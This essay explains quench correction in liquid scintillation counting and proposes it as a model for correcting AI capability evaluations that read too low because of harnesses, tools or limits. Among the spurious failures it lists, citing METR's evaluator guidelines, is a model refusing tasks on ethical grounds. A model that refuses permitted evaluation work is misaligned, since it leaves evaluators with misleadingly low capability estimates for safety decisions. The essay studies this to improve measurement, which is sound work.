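# Quench Correction in Liquid Scintillation Counting as a Model for Correcting AI Evaluations That Underestimate Capability

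## Two measurements that read too low

Liquid scintillation counting measures how much radioactivity a sample contains. Laboratories use it mainly for substances such as tritium and carbon-14, whose beta particles (fast electrons emitted by the nucleus) are often too weak to reach a detector outside the sample. A technician mixes the sample into a liquid that flashes when a beta particle passes through it, and a machine counts the flashes. The count is usually lower than the number of decays, partly because many substances in samples dim the light. Laboratories call this dimming quench, and they routinely measure it in each vial and correct the count.

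A capability evaluation of an AI model is also a count. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks and reports the share it gets right. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes automated benchmark evaluations as a common measurement instrument. This instrument can also read low for reasons that have little to do with the model, such as a badly formatted prompt, a broken tool, or a length limit that cuts the attempt short. Evaluators know this and work hard to find better prompts and tools, but they have no routine equivalent of the quench correction.

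It is an open question whether AI evaluations could have a correction like the one used in liquid scintillation counting. Applying that procedure to them is a proposal, not an established method, and nobody appears to have published the comparison before.

### From decay to count

When a tritium atom in the vial decays, it emits a beta particle that travels a very short way and loses all its energy within a few nanoseconds. The liquid around it, called the cocktail, is mostly solvent with a little scintillator (also called fluor) dissolved in it. Some of the particle's energy becomes heat, some knocks electrons loose, and some excites solvent molecules. The excited molecules pass their energy through the solvent to the scintillator, which releases it as a flash of blue light. *Liquid Scintillation Counting*, a radiation-safety guide from the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, gives the yield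 as about 10 photons per keV (a thousand electronvolts), or 7 to 8 for particles of only a few keV. The brightness of the flash is therefore roughly proportional to the particle's energy.

Two photomultiplier tubes detect light from the vial. A photon that reaches a tube's light-sensitive surface has about a 30% chance of releasing an electron, which the tube multiplies into an electrical pulse. Because each tube also produces stray pulses of its own, the counter accepts an event only when both tubes produce a pulse within about 20 nanoseconds of each other. This coincidence rule excludes most of the noise, but it also excludes real flashes that only one tube registers.

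When both tubes fire, the counter adds their two pulses. The size of the sum, called the pulse height, is proportional to the total light the tubes detected. The counter records one count and assigns it to a channel by pulse height. After a few minutes, the counts in the channels form a pulse-height spectrum, a plot of the number of counts at each height. Beta decay produces electrons of every energy up to a fixed maximum, so the plot is a broad hump rather than a sharp line.

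The machine records counts per minute (CPM), but researchers want to know how many decays per minute (DPM) occurred in the vial. Counting efficiency is CPM divided by DPM, so a vial with 10,000 DPM that gives 4,000 CPM has an efficiency of 40%.

Quench dims the flash from any radioactive substance, but whether it also lowers the count depends on how bright the flash was to begin with. Tritium's beta particles have at most 18.6 keV, and NucWik, a teaching wiki on nuclear chemistry, gives an average of 35 photons per decay. Split evenly between the two tubes, that is 17 or 18 photons each, which release about five electrons. If quench removes three quarters of the light, each tube gets four or five photons and releases 1.3 electrons on average. In nearly half of such decays, at least one tube will by chance release none, so those decays are not counted. Phosphorus-32 emits beta particles of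 up to 1,710 keV. Even one with a tenth of that energy makes about 1,700 photons, and more than 400 remain after the same loss, far more than the coincidence rule requires. Phosphorus-32's pulses get smaller, but almost all still register.

Real tritium is harder to detect than this calculation suggests, because many of its particles carry less than the average energy and some light never reaches a tube. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee guide reports that tritium efficiency fell from 48% to 0.33% across a series of vials with increasing quench. For carbon-14, whose particles carry up to 156 keV, it fell from 92% to 18%. The tritium standards pictured in the same guide each hold 194,433 DPM. Such a vial would give about 93,000 CPM at 48% efficiency but only about 640 at 0.33%, which would look nearly empty to anyone who saw only the counts.

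### From task to score

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software-repair tasks. In each, the model gets a code repository and a description of a fault, and must change the code so that a set of tests passes. A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. The harness supplies everything else it needs for the job: the prompt format, the tools, the agent scaffold (the program that calls the model repeatedly and carries out its commands), the token budget and the scoring code. The token budget is the amount of text the model may read and write before the attempt ends, measured in tokens, the short pieces in which a model handles text.

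*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a harness runs such a task. The harness first builds a prompt from general instructions, the task description, a list of tools and the history so far. The model writes a reply, and the harness has to parse it. The reply may be a final answer, a request to use a tool or a malformed string that is neither. If the model asks to run a command, for example, the harness runs it, adds the output to the history and starts the cycle again. When the history grows too long, the harness compresses it. The attempt ends when the model submits its work or reaches a limit. The scoring code then runs the tests and records a pass or a fail.

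*MedicalHarness* (2026) reduces the harness to three procedures: one builds what the model sees, one executes its actions and updates the task state, and one decides when to stop. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, define it in much the same way and leave scoring to the benchmark. The comparison with a counter works better if the harness includes the scoring code, because a scoring bug can turn a correct solution into a recorded failure, just as a broken tool can.

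A pass can be lost at any of these steps. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists many ways this can happen in its guidelines for evaluators. The agent code may cut off the end of the instructions. The model may refuse on ethical grounds, or submit an answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. Someone may have set the time limit wrongly. METR calls such failures spurious, meaning that they can change a score a great deal, are unrelated to the underlying capability, and can be removed by a small amount of training or a bug-fix. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. METR described these categories as informed guesses that it had not tested experimentally, and "real" includes some failures that a much better tool would have helped to prevent. Still, spurious failures are the natural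 counterpart of quench, and their effect can be large. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 73.4% when its developers had connected it fully to the benchmark and only 19.1% when the connecting code was minimal. In Liu and Han's own runs, however, swapping one finished product for another mostly changed scores little.

Elicitation is the work of getting a trained model to show what it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists common techniques, including prompts that break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several attempts, and scaffolds in which copies of the model criticise each other. Evaluators also use fine-tuning, a little further training on suitable examples. Under-elicitation means that a model scores lower than it would with better elicitation.

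A vial has a definite number of decays per minute, whether or not anyone measures it well. The matching quantity for a model would be its score in the best possible harness, which nobody has. The practical substitute is the best-elicited score, which is the highest score reached with the best harness known at a stated date and cost. The date matters because someone may find a better harness next month, and the cost matters because a larger budget often produces more successes. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of offensive AI, treats a provider's own evaluation as a lower bound that an outsider with a better harness or more computing power can exceed.

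### Why a low reading matters

A safety decision needs an upper bound on a model's capability, not a lower bound. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that yields an upper bound on some measure of risk, which the model will not exceed once it is in use. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves half of a set of hacking tasks. A model scores 35% in the developer's harness and is released without the safeguards. Six months later, its users have a harness in which it scores 60%. The model itself has not changed, so it already needed the safeguards when it was released.

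The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as requiring signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises under-elicitation and matches what potential misusers could do. This amounts to requiring a better harness, the equivalent of a cleaner sample in scintillation counting. Using one is good practice, but it does not give the size of the remaining loss.

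The other usual remedy is a safety margin, an allowance added to the measured score for improvements that others may find later. Such a margin is the closest thing in current practice to a correction, and METR has published research meant to inform its size. But a fixed margin treats every evaluation alike. It will be too small for a model that a bad harness has severely limited and too large for one that the evaluators elicited well, and too large a margin leads to needless restrictions and delay. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) argues that better measurement would reduce the need for large margins. It also describes AI risk measurement as a young field whose methods generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision.

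### What a correction needs

Both measurements have, at least to a first approximation, the same form:

**measured value = efficiency × true value**

A vial's CPM equals its DPM times the counting efficiency. Similarly, a model's score in a given harness equals its best-elicited score, which stands in for the true value, times some efficiency. If the efficiency is known, dividing by it corrects the measurement. Under the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee guide, the laboratory corrects each sample's CPM this way.

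But the measured value alone is not enough to determine the efficiency. A reading of 1,000 CPM could come from a vial of 2,000 DPM counted at 50% efficiency or a vial of 10,000 DPM counted at 10%. Likewise, a score of 30% could come from a model capable of 60%, tested in a harness that loses half its successes, or from a model capable of 33%, tested in a harness that loses a tenth of them. Getting from the reading to the true value requires three more things.

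One requirement for correcting a low reading is an indicator of how much was lost that does not depend on how much there was. In liquid scintillation counting, this indicator comes from the pulse-height spectrum, which quench shifts toward lower heights however radioactive the sample is. An evaluation would need a similar indicator from the record of the attempts, such as the share of runs that hit the token budget or the share of tool requests that are malformed. These are less reliable than a spectrum because they can reflect low ability as well as a bad harness. A weak model, for example, may produce malformed requests even in a good harness.

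A correction also needs calibration with known true values. The laboratory buys or prepares a set of vials with the same known activity, adds a larger dose of a quenching chemical to each successive vial, and records how the efficiency falls as the indicator changes. The nearest equivalent for an evaluation is to run a reference model, whose best-elicited score is already known, in the harness being examined. METR recommends a simple version: evaluators apply their whole procedure to a reference model and check that the score is about what they expect. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) estimates the unknown capability of new models from transcripts, using reference models of known capability to fix the scale. However, it addresses benchmarks that have become too easy to separate good models from better ones, not successes that a harness has lost. *Towards Measurement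 Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) outlines a general theory into which calibrations of this kind might fit.

Finally, the relation between indicator and efficiency has to be the same for the unknown case as for the known cases used in calibration. Even in the counter this holds only within limits, because efficiency also depends on the radioactive substance, the cocktail and how the technician prepared the sample. A laboratory therefore calibrates for the type of sample it means to count. I expect this to be the hardest requirement to meet for AI models.

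The evidence so far is not encouraging. Zhang and colleagues hold that the harness often matters as much as the choice of model, while Liu and Han find that switching between production harnesses changes about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same one. But both report that a harness's effect depends on the model. In Liu and Han's runs, the coding harness OpenCode scored lower than the two other harnesses with one model, but higher than both with another model on a harder set of tasks. A correction calibrated on the first model's results would move the second model's score in the wrong direction.

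## How a counter detects quench

Quench dims every flash in the vial, which shifts the whole pulse-height spectrum, and a counter detects quench by measuring that shift. A single weak pulse isn't enough, because it could come from a low-energy particle in an unquenched vial or a high-energy particle in a heavily quenched one. Some quench indicators use the spectrum of the sample itself. Others use a second spectrum, which the counter produces by moving its own radioactive source next to the vial.

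### Where the light goes

Energy passes from the particle to the solvent, then to the scintillator, and then as light to the tubes. Each kind of quench acts at a different point along this path.

Ionization quench acts first. When a particle gives up its energy over a very short track, the excited and ionized molecules it leaves are crowded together, and they lose much of their energy to one another as heat before they can pass it on. Alpha particles, helium nuclei far heavier than electrons, lose the most. *Calibration of a Liquid Scintillation Counter for Alpha, Beta and Cerenkov Counting* (Scarpitta and Fisenne, 1996), a US Department of Energy report, gives a yield of one photon per keV for alpha particles and ten for beta particles. Alpha particles of 3,000 to 9,000 keV therefore appear in the spectrum at only about 100 to 600 keV. The slowest beta particles have a milder form of the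 same loss, so they yield fewer photons per keV than faster ones. Ionization quench depends mostly on the particle, so it is much the same in every vial of a given nuclide (a radioactive isotope, such as tritium), and a laboratory has little need to measure it vial by vial.

Chemical quench varies from vial to vial. It acts while energy is passing from the solvent to the scintillator, so the lost energy never becomes light. The solvent is an aromatic compound such as toluene, whose ring-shaped molecules have mobile electrons that help transfer the energy. According to Thomson's *Use and Preparation of Quench Curves in Liquid Scintillation Counting*, a note from the instrument maker PerkinElmer, any substance that readily captures electrons leaves fewer available for the transfer. Bjørnstad's *Interfering Processes*, a teaching page from the University of Oslo, adds that acid can react with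 the scintillator, some molecules turn the energy into vibration and then heat, and a large amount of any inert ingredient moves the solvent molecules further apart. Compounds containing chlorine or other halogens, such as carbon tetrachloride, are especially strong quenchers.

In colour quench the scintillator flashes, but something coloured in the vial absorbs part of the light before it gets out. The scintillator emits violet and blue light, and yellow, red and brown substances absorb blue, so these are the worst colours for a sample. Blood is a common example. Technicians bleach it with peroxide, but Bjørnstad warns that they must then remove any leftover peroxide, because it causes chemical quench. Peroxide also sets off chemiluminescence, light from a chemical reaction that the counter can register as decays.

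Some authors add a fourth kind, physical quench, but disagree on what it covers. Bjørnstad applies the term to solid particles, precipitates and fingerprints on the glass, which block light on its way out. *Quench, Counting Efficiency, and Quench Correction*, a guide from Revvity, which sells scintillation counters, applies it to a radioactive substance that is not properly mixed with the cocktail, for example because it is stuck to a solid support. The beta particle may then lose its energy before it reaches the liquid.

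### Dimmer pulses and fewer counts

Suppose a technician prepares seven vials, each with 210,000 DPM of tritium, and adds more nitric acid to each than to the last. The least quenched vial might give 126,000 CPM, an efficiency of 60%, and the most quenched only 16,000 CPM, or about 8%. The extra acid would have removed 87% of the counts without changing the number of decays.

A similar series of carbon-14 vials would look quite different. Suppose that quench lowers the maximum pulse height from 156 to 32 keV, so that about four fifths of the light has gone. The efficiency might still fall only from 95% to 87%. (A pulse height in keV is the energy of the particle that would give such a pulse in an unquenched vial. The particles themselves have as much energy as before.)

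The difference follows from the same photon arithmetic used for tritium and phosphorus-32. A carbon-14 beta particle has about 49 keV on average and produces about 490 photons. If a fifth of them survive, each tube receives about 50 and releases about 15 electrons, so the chance that either tube registers nothing is negligible. After the same loss, the average tritium decay would fail the coincidence rule more than half the time. Carbon-14 still loses some counts, because its weakest beta particles produce no more light than tritium's.

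Quench therefore shifts the pulses in a spectrum toward lower heights and removes those already near the bottom, where most of tritium's pulses are.

A low count is a poor sign of quench, and under some settings quench can even raise the count. Laboratories often count only the pulses within a chosen range of heights, called a window, to exclude background or a second nuclide. Scarpitta and Fisenne note that quench can increase the counts in a fixed low-energy window because it shifts larger pulses down into that window. With the carbon-14 series, a window from 0 to 32 keV would miss the brighter pulses of the unquenched vial but include every surviving pulse of the most quenched one. A technician using only that window might conclude that the quenched vial was more radioactive.

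### Indicators from the sample's own spectrum

The oldest way to measure the shift is the channels ratio method, which needs only two windows. As Bjørnstad describes it, one window covers the whole spectrum and the other covers only its upper part. Quench moves counts out of the upper part, so the ratio of counts in the two windows changes.

Suppose an unquenched vial gives 10,000 CPM in the whole spectrum and 4,000 in the upper part, a ratio of 0.40. The same activity in a quenched vial might give 7,000 and 700, a ratio of 0.10. An equally quenched vial with twice the activity would give 14,000 and 1,400, and the ratio would still be 0.10 because the activity cancels out.

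A ratio of two windows ignores where the counts lie within each window. The spectral index of the sample, or SIS, uses the whole spectrum. It is the average channel number, with each channel weighted by its counts:

**SIS = K × Σ(i × nᵢ) / Σnᵢ**

Here i is the channel number, nᵢ is the number of counts in that channel, and K is a constant that relates the result to the nuclide's maximum energy. For example, a toy spectrum with 500 counts in channel 2, 300 in channel 6 and 200 in channel 10 has a weighted sum of 1,000 + 1,800 + 2,000 = 4,800. Dividing by the 1,000 counts gives a mean of 4.8.

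If quench halves every pulse, the counts move to channels 1, 3 and 5. If half of the dimmest group also fails the coincidence rule, the weighted sum becomes 250 + 900 + 1,000 = 2,150, over 750 counts, and the mean is 2.9. The light has halved, but the mean has fallen by only 40%, because half of the dimmest pulses have dropped out and no longer pull the average down. Any indicator taken from the sample's spectrum has this bias, because it can use only the decays that the counter recorded. The bias matters most for tritium, which loses the most counts.

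A more familiar problem is that decays are random, so a window that should hold n counts will typically be off by about the square root of n. A vial that gives 20,000 CPM produces 100,000 counts in five minutes. If a tenth of them belong in the upper window, that window will hold 10,000, give or take 100, and the ratio is accurate to about 1%. A vial that gives 20 CPM produces only 100 counts in the same time. Its upper window should hold 10, give or take 3, so the ratio could easily come out at 0.07 or 0.13. The SIS is also imprecise at low counts, because a hundred counts spread over a broad hump do not determine its average very precisely.

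Background makes this worse. Scarpitta and Fisenne measured an average of about 21 CPM in the low-energy window from glass vials containing only pure water. At that level, background would make up roughly half of the spectrum of a 20 CPM sample. The laboratory can subtract an average background spectrum, but not the random variation around it.

Thomson advises against using the SIS below 500 CPM, and Revvity does not recommend it for samples of low activity. But quench itself can push a vial below such a limit. If the vials in the nitric acid series held a hundredth of the tritium, 2,100 DPM each, the least quenched would give about 1,260 CPM, well above Thomson's limit. The most quenched would give about 160 CPM, too few to use the SIS to measure its quench.

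The sample's spectrum also depends on which nuclide is in the vial. Carbon-14 that has lost 88% of its light gives pulses no higher than those of unquenched tritium. Someone who knows the vial contains carbon-14 can tell from the spectrum that the sample is severely quenched, but anyone else might mistake it for unquenched tritium. If the vial contains both nuclides, the average channel depends on their proportions as well as on the quench. Thomson says such mixed samples require an external standard.

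### A second spectrum from a known source

An external standard is a gamma source inside the counter, usually sealed and kept behind shielding until the counter uses it. Because the source is the same every time, any change in the spectrum it produces must come mainly from the vial.

The counter moves the source to a fixed position beside or beneath the vial. The source's gamma rays, unlike tritium's beta particles, pass easily through the vial wall. Some of them knock electrons in the cocktail out of their atoms. These electrons, called Compton electrons, are very similar to beta particles. They make the cocktail flash in the same way, and whatever quenches the sample's own flashes quenches these too.

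The counter then records a spectrum for a short time. The sample keeps decaying while the source is in place, so this spectrum contains both kinds of flash. The counter also measures the vial without the source and subtracts the sample's share. This leaves only the spectrum of the Compton electrons, and its position shows how much light the vial lets through.

This spectrum has a useful landmark. A gamma ray gives an electron more energy in a head-on collision than in a glancing one, but never all of its energy. The most it can give is

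**E(max) = 2E² / (511 + 2E)**

where E is the gamma ray's energy in keV and 511 keV is the energy equivalent of the electron's mass. Caesium-137 emits gamma rays of 662 keV, which can give an electron at most 478 keV. For the main gamma ray of barium-133, at 356 keV, the limit is 207 keV. The spectrum falls away steeply near this limit, and physicists call the drop the Compton edge. In an unquenched vial the edge is always in the same place, and quench moves it down.

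Manufacturers have used different sources and different ways of turning the second spectrum into a number. The three best-known of these numbers are the H-number, SQP(E) and tSIE.

### H-number, SQP(E) and tSIE

*A new method of quench monitoring in liquid scintillation counting* (Horrocks, 1978) set out the theory of the H-number, the distance the Compton edge has moved. The method locates the edge where the spectrum falls most steeply, in both an unquenched vial and the sample, and subtracts one channel number from the other.

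What makes this distance meaningful is a logarithmic scale. Suppose that a pulse of height h goes into channel a + b log h, where a and b are constants of the instrument. Let the pulse height at the edge be h₀ in the unquenched vial. If quench lets only a fraction f of the light through, the height at the edge falls to f × h₀. The H-number is then

**H = (a + b log h₀) − (a + b log(f × h₀)) = b log(1/f)**

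The constant a cancels, and so does h₀, which depends on the energy of the gamma ray. The H-number therefore depends only on the fraction of light that gets through and the known constant b. An unquenched vial has an H-number of zero. If a tenfold difference in pulse height covers 300 channels, for example, a vial that lets through half the light has an H-number of 90, and one that lets through a quarter has 181. The derivation assumes that quench removes the same fraction of light from every flash, which is a good approximation.

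SQP(E), used on counters from the Finnish maker Wallac, depends on the upper end of the external standard's spectrum instead of its steepest point. It is the channel below which nearly all of the standard's counts lie. If the share is set at 99.5%, for example, and there are 40,000 counts, 200 of them lie above that channel. The position of the 200th count from the top is fairly stable, whereas a single stray event could move the highest count a long way. Quench moves all the pulses down, so SQP(E) falls as quench rises.

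The transformed spectral index of the external standard (tSIE) is also based on an endpoint, but one found by extrapolation. Revvity describes the procedure for counters with a barium-133 source. The software first transforms the spectrum, in effect by adding up the counts from the top down, so that the new curve shows how many counts lie above each pulse height. It then finds where the curve reaches 20% and 10% of the counts and extends a straight line through those two points to the horizontal axis. Finally, it scales the result so that an unquenched vial reads 1,000. Scarpitta and Fisenne, who used such a counter, give zero as the value for a totally quenched sample.

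Suppose, in an idealised case, that 20% of the counts in the unquenched vial lie above 100 keV and 10% lie above 130 keV. The line through these points drops ten percentage points over 30 keV, so it reaches zero at 160 keV, which the software sets to a tSIE of 1,000. If another vial lets through half of the light, the points move to 50 and 65 keV, the line reaches zero at 80 keV, and the tSIE is 500. Both points depend on a sizeable share of the counts, so a few stray pulses at the high-energy end hardly affect them.

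The three numbers are not interchangeable. The H-number rises with quench while the other two fall, and a reading of 500 on one scale does not correspond to a fixed value on another. Revvity describes SQP(E) as Wallac's name for tSIE. The two serve the same purpose but are calculated differently. A laboratory that changes its counter therefore cannot carry over its old readings.

### An indicator that ignores the sample's activity

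According to Thomson, tSIE does not depend on the nuclide in the vial or on its activity. To find out how much quenching chemical to use in a set of standards, he suggests adding various amounts to vials of plain cocktail, with no radioactivity, and measuring the tSIE of each. A channels ratio or an SIS would be meaningless for such a vial, because there is no sample spectrum to calculate it from. Because tSIE is measured with an external standard, the reading is as good for a vial with no counts of its own as for one that gives 100,000 CPM.

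This solves the problem with the weak tritium vials. The most quenched vial gives only 160 CPM, but the indicator uses flashes from the gamma source, which stay plentiful even when the sample is weak. The bias from missing decays also shrinks, because many Compton electrons have far more energy than any tritium beta particle and still produce detectable flashes after heavy quench.

An external standard also detects quench that barely lowers the sample's count. In the carbon-14 example, quench removes four fifths of the light but lowers the efficiency by only eight percentage points. On the idealised scale above, the tSIE would drop from 1,000 to about 200. Real instruments do not follow that scale exactly, but the indicator would still fall a long way. The laboratory would then know to expect a heavy loss of counts if it put tritium into the same mixture.

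The drawback of this independence is that the indicator measures lost light, not lost counts. The same tSIE can correspond to an efficiency close to 100% for phosphorus-32 and a very low one for tritium, so the laboratory needs a separate quench curve for each nuclide to convert the reading into an efficiency. The external standard can also miss a loss that affects only the sample. If tritium is stuck to a filter, its beta particles may stop inside the filter, while the gamma source produces Compton electrons throughout the surrounding liquid. The tSIE may then look excellent even though the counter is missing most of the decays.

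In an AI evaluation, the share of malformed tool requests is the same type of indicator as the SIS, since it comes from the attempts being scored. The counterpart of the external standard would be a set of probe tasks that the model can certainly do in a good harness. Evaluators would run these in the harness under test, and a failure would point to the harness whatever the model's score on the real tasks, even zero.

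## How a laboratory corrects for quench, and how the correction goes wrong

A laboratory usually converts a quench indicator into a counting efficiency with a quench curve, a plot of efficiency against the indicator for vials of known activity. When the correction fails, it is usually because those vials differ from the sample in some way.

### Making and reading a quench curve

The usual set has about ten vials with the same known activity of one nuclide and increasing amounts of quencher. The counter measures each vial's CPM and quench indicator. The technician divides each CPM by the known DPM to get an efficiency, plots the efficiencies against the indicator readings, and draws a smooth curve through the points.

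Laboratories can buy such a set or mix their own. Revvity sells tritium standards as ten sealed glass ampoules, with nitromethane as the quencher. In *Toward an efficient determination of tissue-free water tritium in food*, each vial held half a millilitre of tritium solution, 12 millilitres of cocktail, water, and a dose of carbon tetrachloride that rose from vial to vial. The vials with the largest doses held less water, which kept the total volume at about 20 millilitres. Volume and water content also affect the efficiency, so if they had changed along with the quencher, the curve would have combined their effects with the quencher's.

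Many laboratories draw the line by fitting a single cubic equation to all the points. Lilley (1987), in *Quench Correction in Liquid Scintillation Counting*, compared the fitting routines that a microcomputer could run and preferred a cubic spline, which uses a separate cubic between each pair of neighbouring points and joins the pieces smoothly.

Suppose that two neighbouring tritium standards have an SIS (the average channel of the sample's own spectrum) of 11 and 13, and efficiencies of 38% and 58%. An unknown tritium sample gives 36,000 CPM and has an SIS of 12. That is halfway between the standards, so its efficiency is about 48%, and its activity is

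**36,000 / 0.48 = 75,000 DPM**

Now suppose the counter reads the SIS half a unit too low, at 11.5. The curve gives an efficiency of 43%, and the same count becomes 83,700 DPM. Because the tritium curve is steep, a 4% error in the indicator causes a 12% error in the activity. A carbon-14 curve is much flatter when quench is light. If the efficiency is 90% and changes by only one percentage point per unit of SIS, the same half-unit error shifts the result by about 0.6%.

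Errors in the standards are harder to notice. If each standard contains 2% less tritium than labeled, every efficiency on the curve will be 2% too low, which makes the calculated activity of every sample about 2% too high. Recounting the samples does not help, because each repeat has the same error.

The curve also ends at the most heavily quenched standard. Extending it to a sample quenched more than that is a guess, and with tritium the guess falls where efficiency is lowest and a small absolute error in efficiency most distorts the calculated activity. It is safer to dilute the sample or prepare more heavily quenched standards.

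### Adding a known amount to the sample

An internal standard avoids the curve altogether. The technician counts the sample, adds a known amount of the same nuclide to the vial, and counts it again. The extra counts show what fraction of the added decays the counter detects in that particular mixture:

**efficiency = (CPM after − CPM before) / DPM added**

For example, a vial gives 1,000 CPM. The technician adds 400,000 DPM, and the count rises to 101,000 CPM. The addition produced 100,000 CPM from 400,000 DPM, so the efficiency is 0.25, and the original sample had 1,000 / 0.25 = 4,000 DPM. The technician can calculate this without knowing what the quencher was or whether the quenching came from a chemical or a colour.

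The result assumes that the technician added 400,000 DPM. If the pipette delivered 5% less, the count would rise by only 95,000, the efficiency would appear to be 23.75%, and the answer would be about 4,200 DPM. The addition must also not change the quench, so technicians use a small volume of a concentrated solution that contains no strong quencher. Finally, the counter must measure the second, much higher count rate as accurately as the first.

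The added activity also has to be large compared with the sample's. If the technician had added only 400 DPM, the count would have risen from 1,000 to about 1,100. With one-minute counts, the random error in the difference is about 46 counts, so the calculated efficiency could easily be 14% or 36%.

Finally, the added nuclide must behave like the nuclide already in the vial. *Liquid scintillation counting at the limit of detection in biogeosciences* warns that samples with a high salt content, or a very high or low pH, need a carefully chosen cocktail to form a stable mixture. If the sample's tritium sits in separate droplets and the added tritium dissolves in the cocktail, the technician measures the counting efficiency for the added tritium and applies it to the sample's tritium, which the counter detects less well.

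An internal standard also spoils the sample, because the laboratory can't remove the added activity. *Assessment of Radiation Dose from the Consumption of Bottled Drinking Water* describes a way to avoid this. The laboratory prepared two vials of each water, one with 8 millilitres of sample and the other with 7 millilitres of sample and 1 millilitre of a calibrated standard, and counted both for 720 minutes. The method accounts for chemical and colour quench in each water separately, but it takes twice the counting time and treats the two vials as equally quenched, although one contains slightly less sample. *Determination of Total Tritium in Urine from Residents*, a study of people living near nuclear power plants in Qinshan, China, also used added tritium and reports an efficiency of 35.2%.

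A laboratory with a few unusual samples may well prefer this method. For hundreds of similar samples, a quench curve saves much work because each sample needs only one vial, one count and a brief exposure to the external standard.

### Methods that need no curve for the nuclide

Both methods described so far require a solution of the same nuclide with a known activity. For a rare nuclide, a laboratory may be unable to buy one, and the first such solution has to be measured without an existing standard. Physicists have developed several methods for these cases.

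Integral counting is the simplest method. The technician counts all the pulses above some cutoff height, repeats this with higher cutoffs, and plots the counts against the cutoff. The higher cutoffs exclude dim flashes, some of which the counter misses, so a line through these points, extended back to the detection threshold (the dimmest flash the counter can register), estimates the count without those losses.

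A carbon-14 vial with 10,000 DPM might give 7,800 CPM above 20 keV, 6,700 above 30 and 5,600 above 40, a drop of 110 CPM for each keV. A straight line through these counts, extended down to a threshold of 1 keV, reaches about 9,900 CPM. If quench then halves every pulse, the same counts appear above 10, 15 and 20 keV. The line is now twice as steep but still reaches about 9,800 CPM at the threshold, so the estimate hardly changes. The method works much less well for tritium, because most of its pulses are already near the threshold and there is little reliable line to extend.

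The triple-to-double coincidence ratio method, or TDCR, uses a counter with three photomultiplier tubes instead of two. The counter records how often all three tubes fire together and how often at least two of them do. As the flashes get dimmer, the triple count falls faster than the double count, so their ratio shows how likely a tube is to respond. If each tube has the same chance p of responding to a decay, then

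**triple efficiency = p³**

**double efficiency = 3p² − 2p³**

and the ratio of the two is p / (3 − 2p). Suppose the counter records 10,000 double coincidences a minute, and 5,000 of these are also triple. The ratio is 0.5, which makes p equal to 0.75 and the double efficiency 84%. The activity is 10,000 / 0.84, or about 11,900 DPM. This calculation uses no standard of any kind.

But real beta particles have a range of energies, and the weakest may fire no tube. Suppose the vial also contains an equal number of decays too faint for the counter to detect. The double and triple counts stay the same, and so does their ratio, but the activity is now 23,700 DPM. TDCR therefore needs outside information about the missing decays. Physicists calculate the nuclide's energy spectrum from theory, and a computer program finds the light yield that would produce the measured ratio from that spectrum. If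 the spectrum is inaccurate, the calculated activity can be wrong even when the ratio is measured perfectly.

NIST's procedure for calibrating customers' solutions, *Beta-Particle Emitting Radionuclides* (2022), includes a test of this calculation. Staff deliberately lower the efficiency, by adding a quencher or putting grey filters on the vials, and calculate the activity each time. The calculated activity should be the same at every efficiency. If it drifts as the efficiency falls, something in the model is wrong, and staff can discover this without knowing the true activity.

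Commercial counters sometimes use a shortcut. According to LabLogic, the Hidex 300 SL divides the CPM by the ratio, as if the ratio were the efficiency. For the two imaginary vials above, this would give 20,000 DPM each, far too much for one and somewhat too little for the other. The shortcut is more reasonable for tritium, which does have many faint decays, but LabLogic says a stored quench curve is more accurate. *Tritium Analysis in Urine by the Triple-to-Double Coincidence Ratio Method* (Lecompte, Rosset and colleagues, 2020) assessed the same counter for routine urine tests.

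CIEMAT/NIST efficiency tracing, named after the Spanish and American standards laboratories whose researchers developed it, uses tritium standards to find an ordinary two-tube counter's efficiency for a different nuclide. Zimmerman and Collé (1997), in *Standardization of 63Ni by 4πβ Liquid Scintillation Spectrometry With 3H-Standard Efficiency Tracing*, explain that tritium is a good choice because its weak beta particles make it very sensitive to quench.

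The link between the two nuclides is a number M, the energy in keV needed to release one electron in a tube. M describes the vial and the counter, and should be the same for any nuclide in the same mixture. A decay of energy E releases about E / M electrons in each tube, leaving aside some smaller corrections. By the rules of chance, a tube that should release n electrons on average releases none with probability e⁻ⁿ, so the probability that both tubes respond is

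**(1 − e⁻ⁿ)²**

In a simplified case, a tritium standard has an efficiency of 40%. The formula gives 40% when n is 1, and tritium's average energy is about 5.7 keV, so M must be about 5.7 keV per electron. Nickel-63's beta particles average about 17 keV, so in the same mixture they would release about three electrons per tube, which gives an efficiency of about 90%. The real calculation adds up the results for every energy in each spectrum, because using only the average leaves out the faint decays. It also allows for the lower light yield of slow electrons.

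NIST staff prepare a series of tritium vials with different amounts of quencher, find M for each from its known activity, and fit a curve of M against the quench indicator. They then read the indicator of the unknown sample, get M from that curve, and look up the efficiency for the sample's own nuclide in a table that the program has calculated from the theory of beta decay. The method still uses a quench curve, but the curve is measured with tritium instead of the sample's nuclide.

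All of this assumes that a given indicator reading corresponds to the same M for every nuclide, so laboratories make the tritium vials as similar to the sample vials as they can. In *First direct determination of the 93Mo half-life*, for example, physicists at PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, used efficiency tracing alongside TDCR and prepared all the samples, including the tritium ones, from a single batch of cocktail.

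### One curve for one set of conditions

An ordinary quench curve holds for one nuclide, one instrument, one counting window and one cocktail. Using the wrong nuclide's curve causes the largest errors. Suppose a moderately quenched mixture has an efficiency of 48% for tritium and 93% for carbon-14. A carbon-14 sample with 100,000 DPM then gives 93,000 CPM, and someone who reads the efficiency from the tritium curve will report about 194,000 DPM.

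Changing the window causes a similar error. If the technician makes the curve with a wide window and later narrows the window to reduce background, the sample loses counts that the standards kept. The error varies with quench, because quench moves pulses across the edges of the window.

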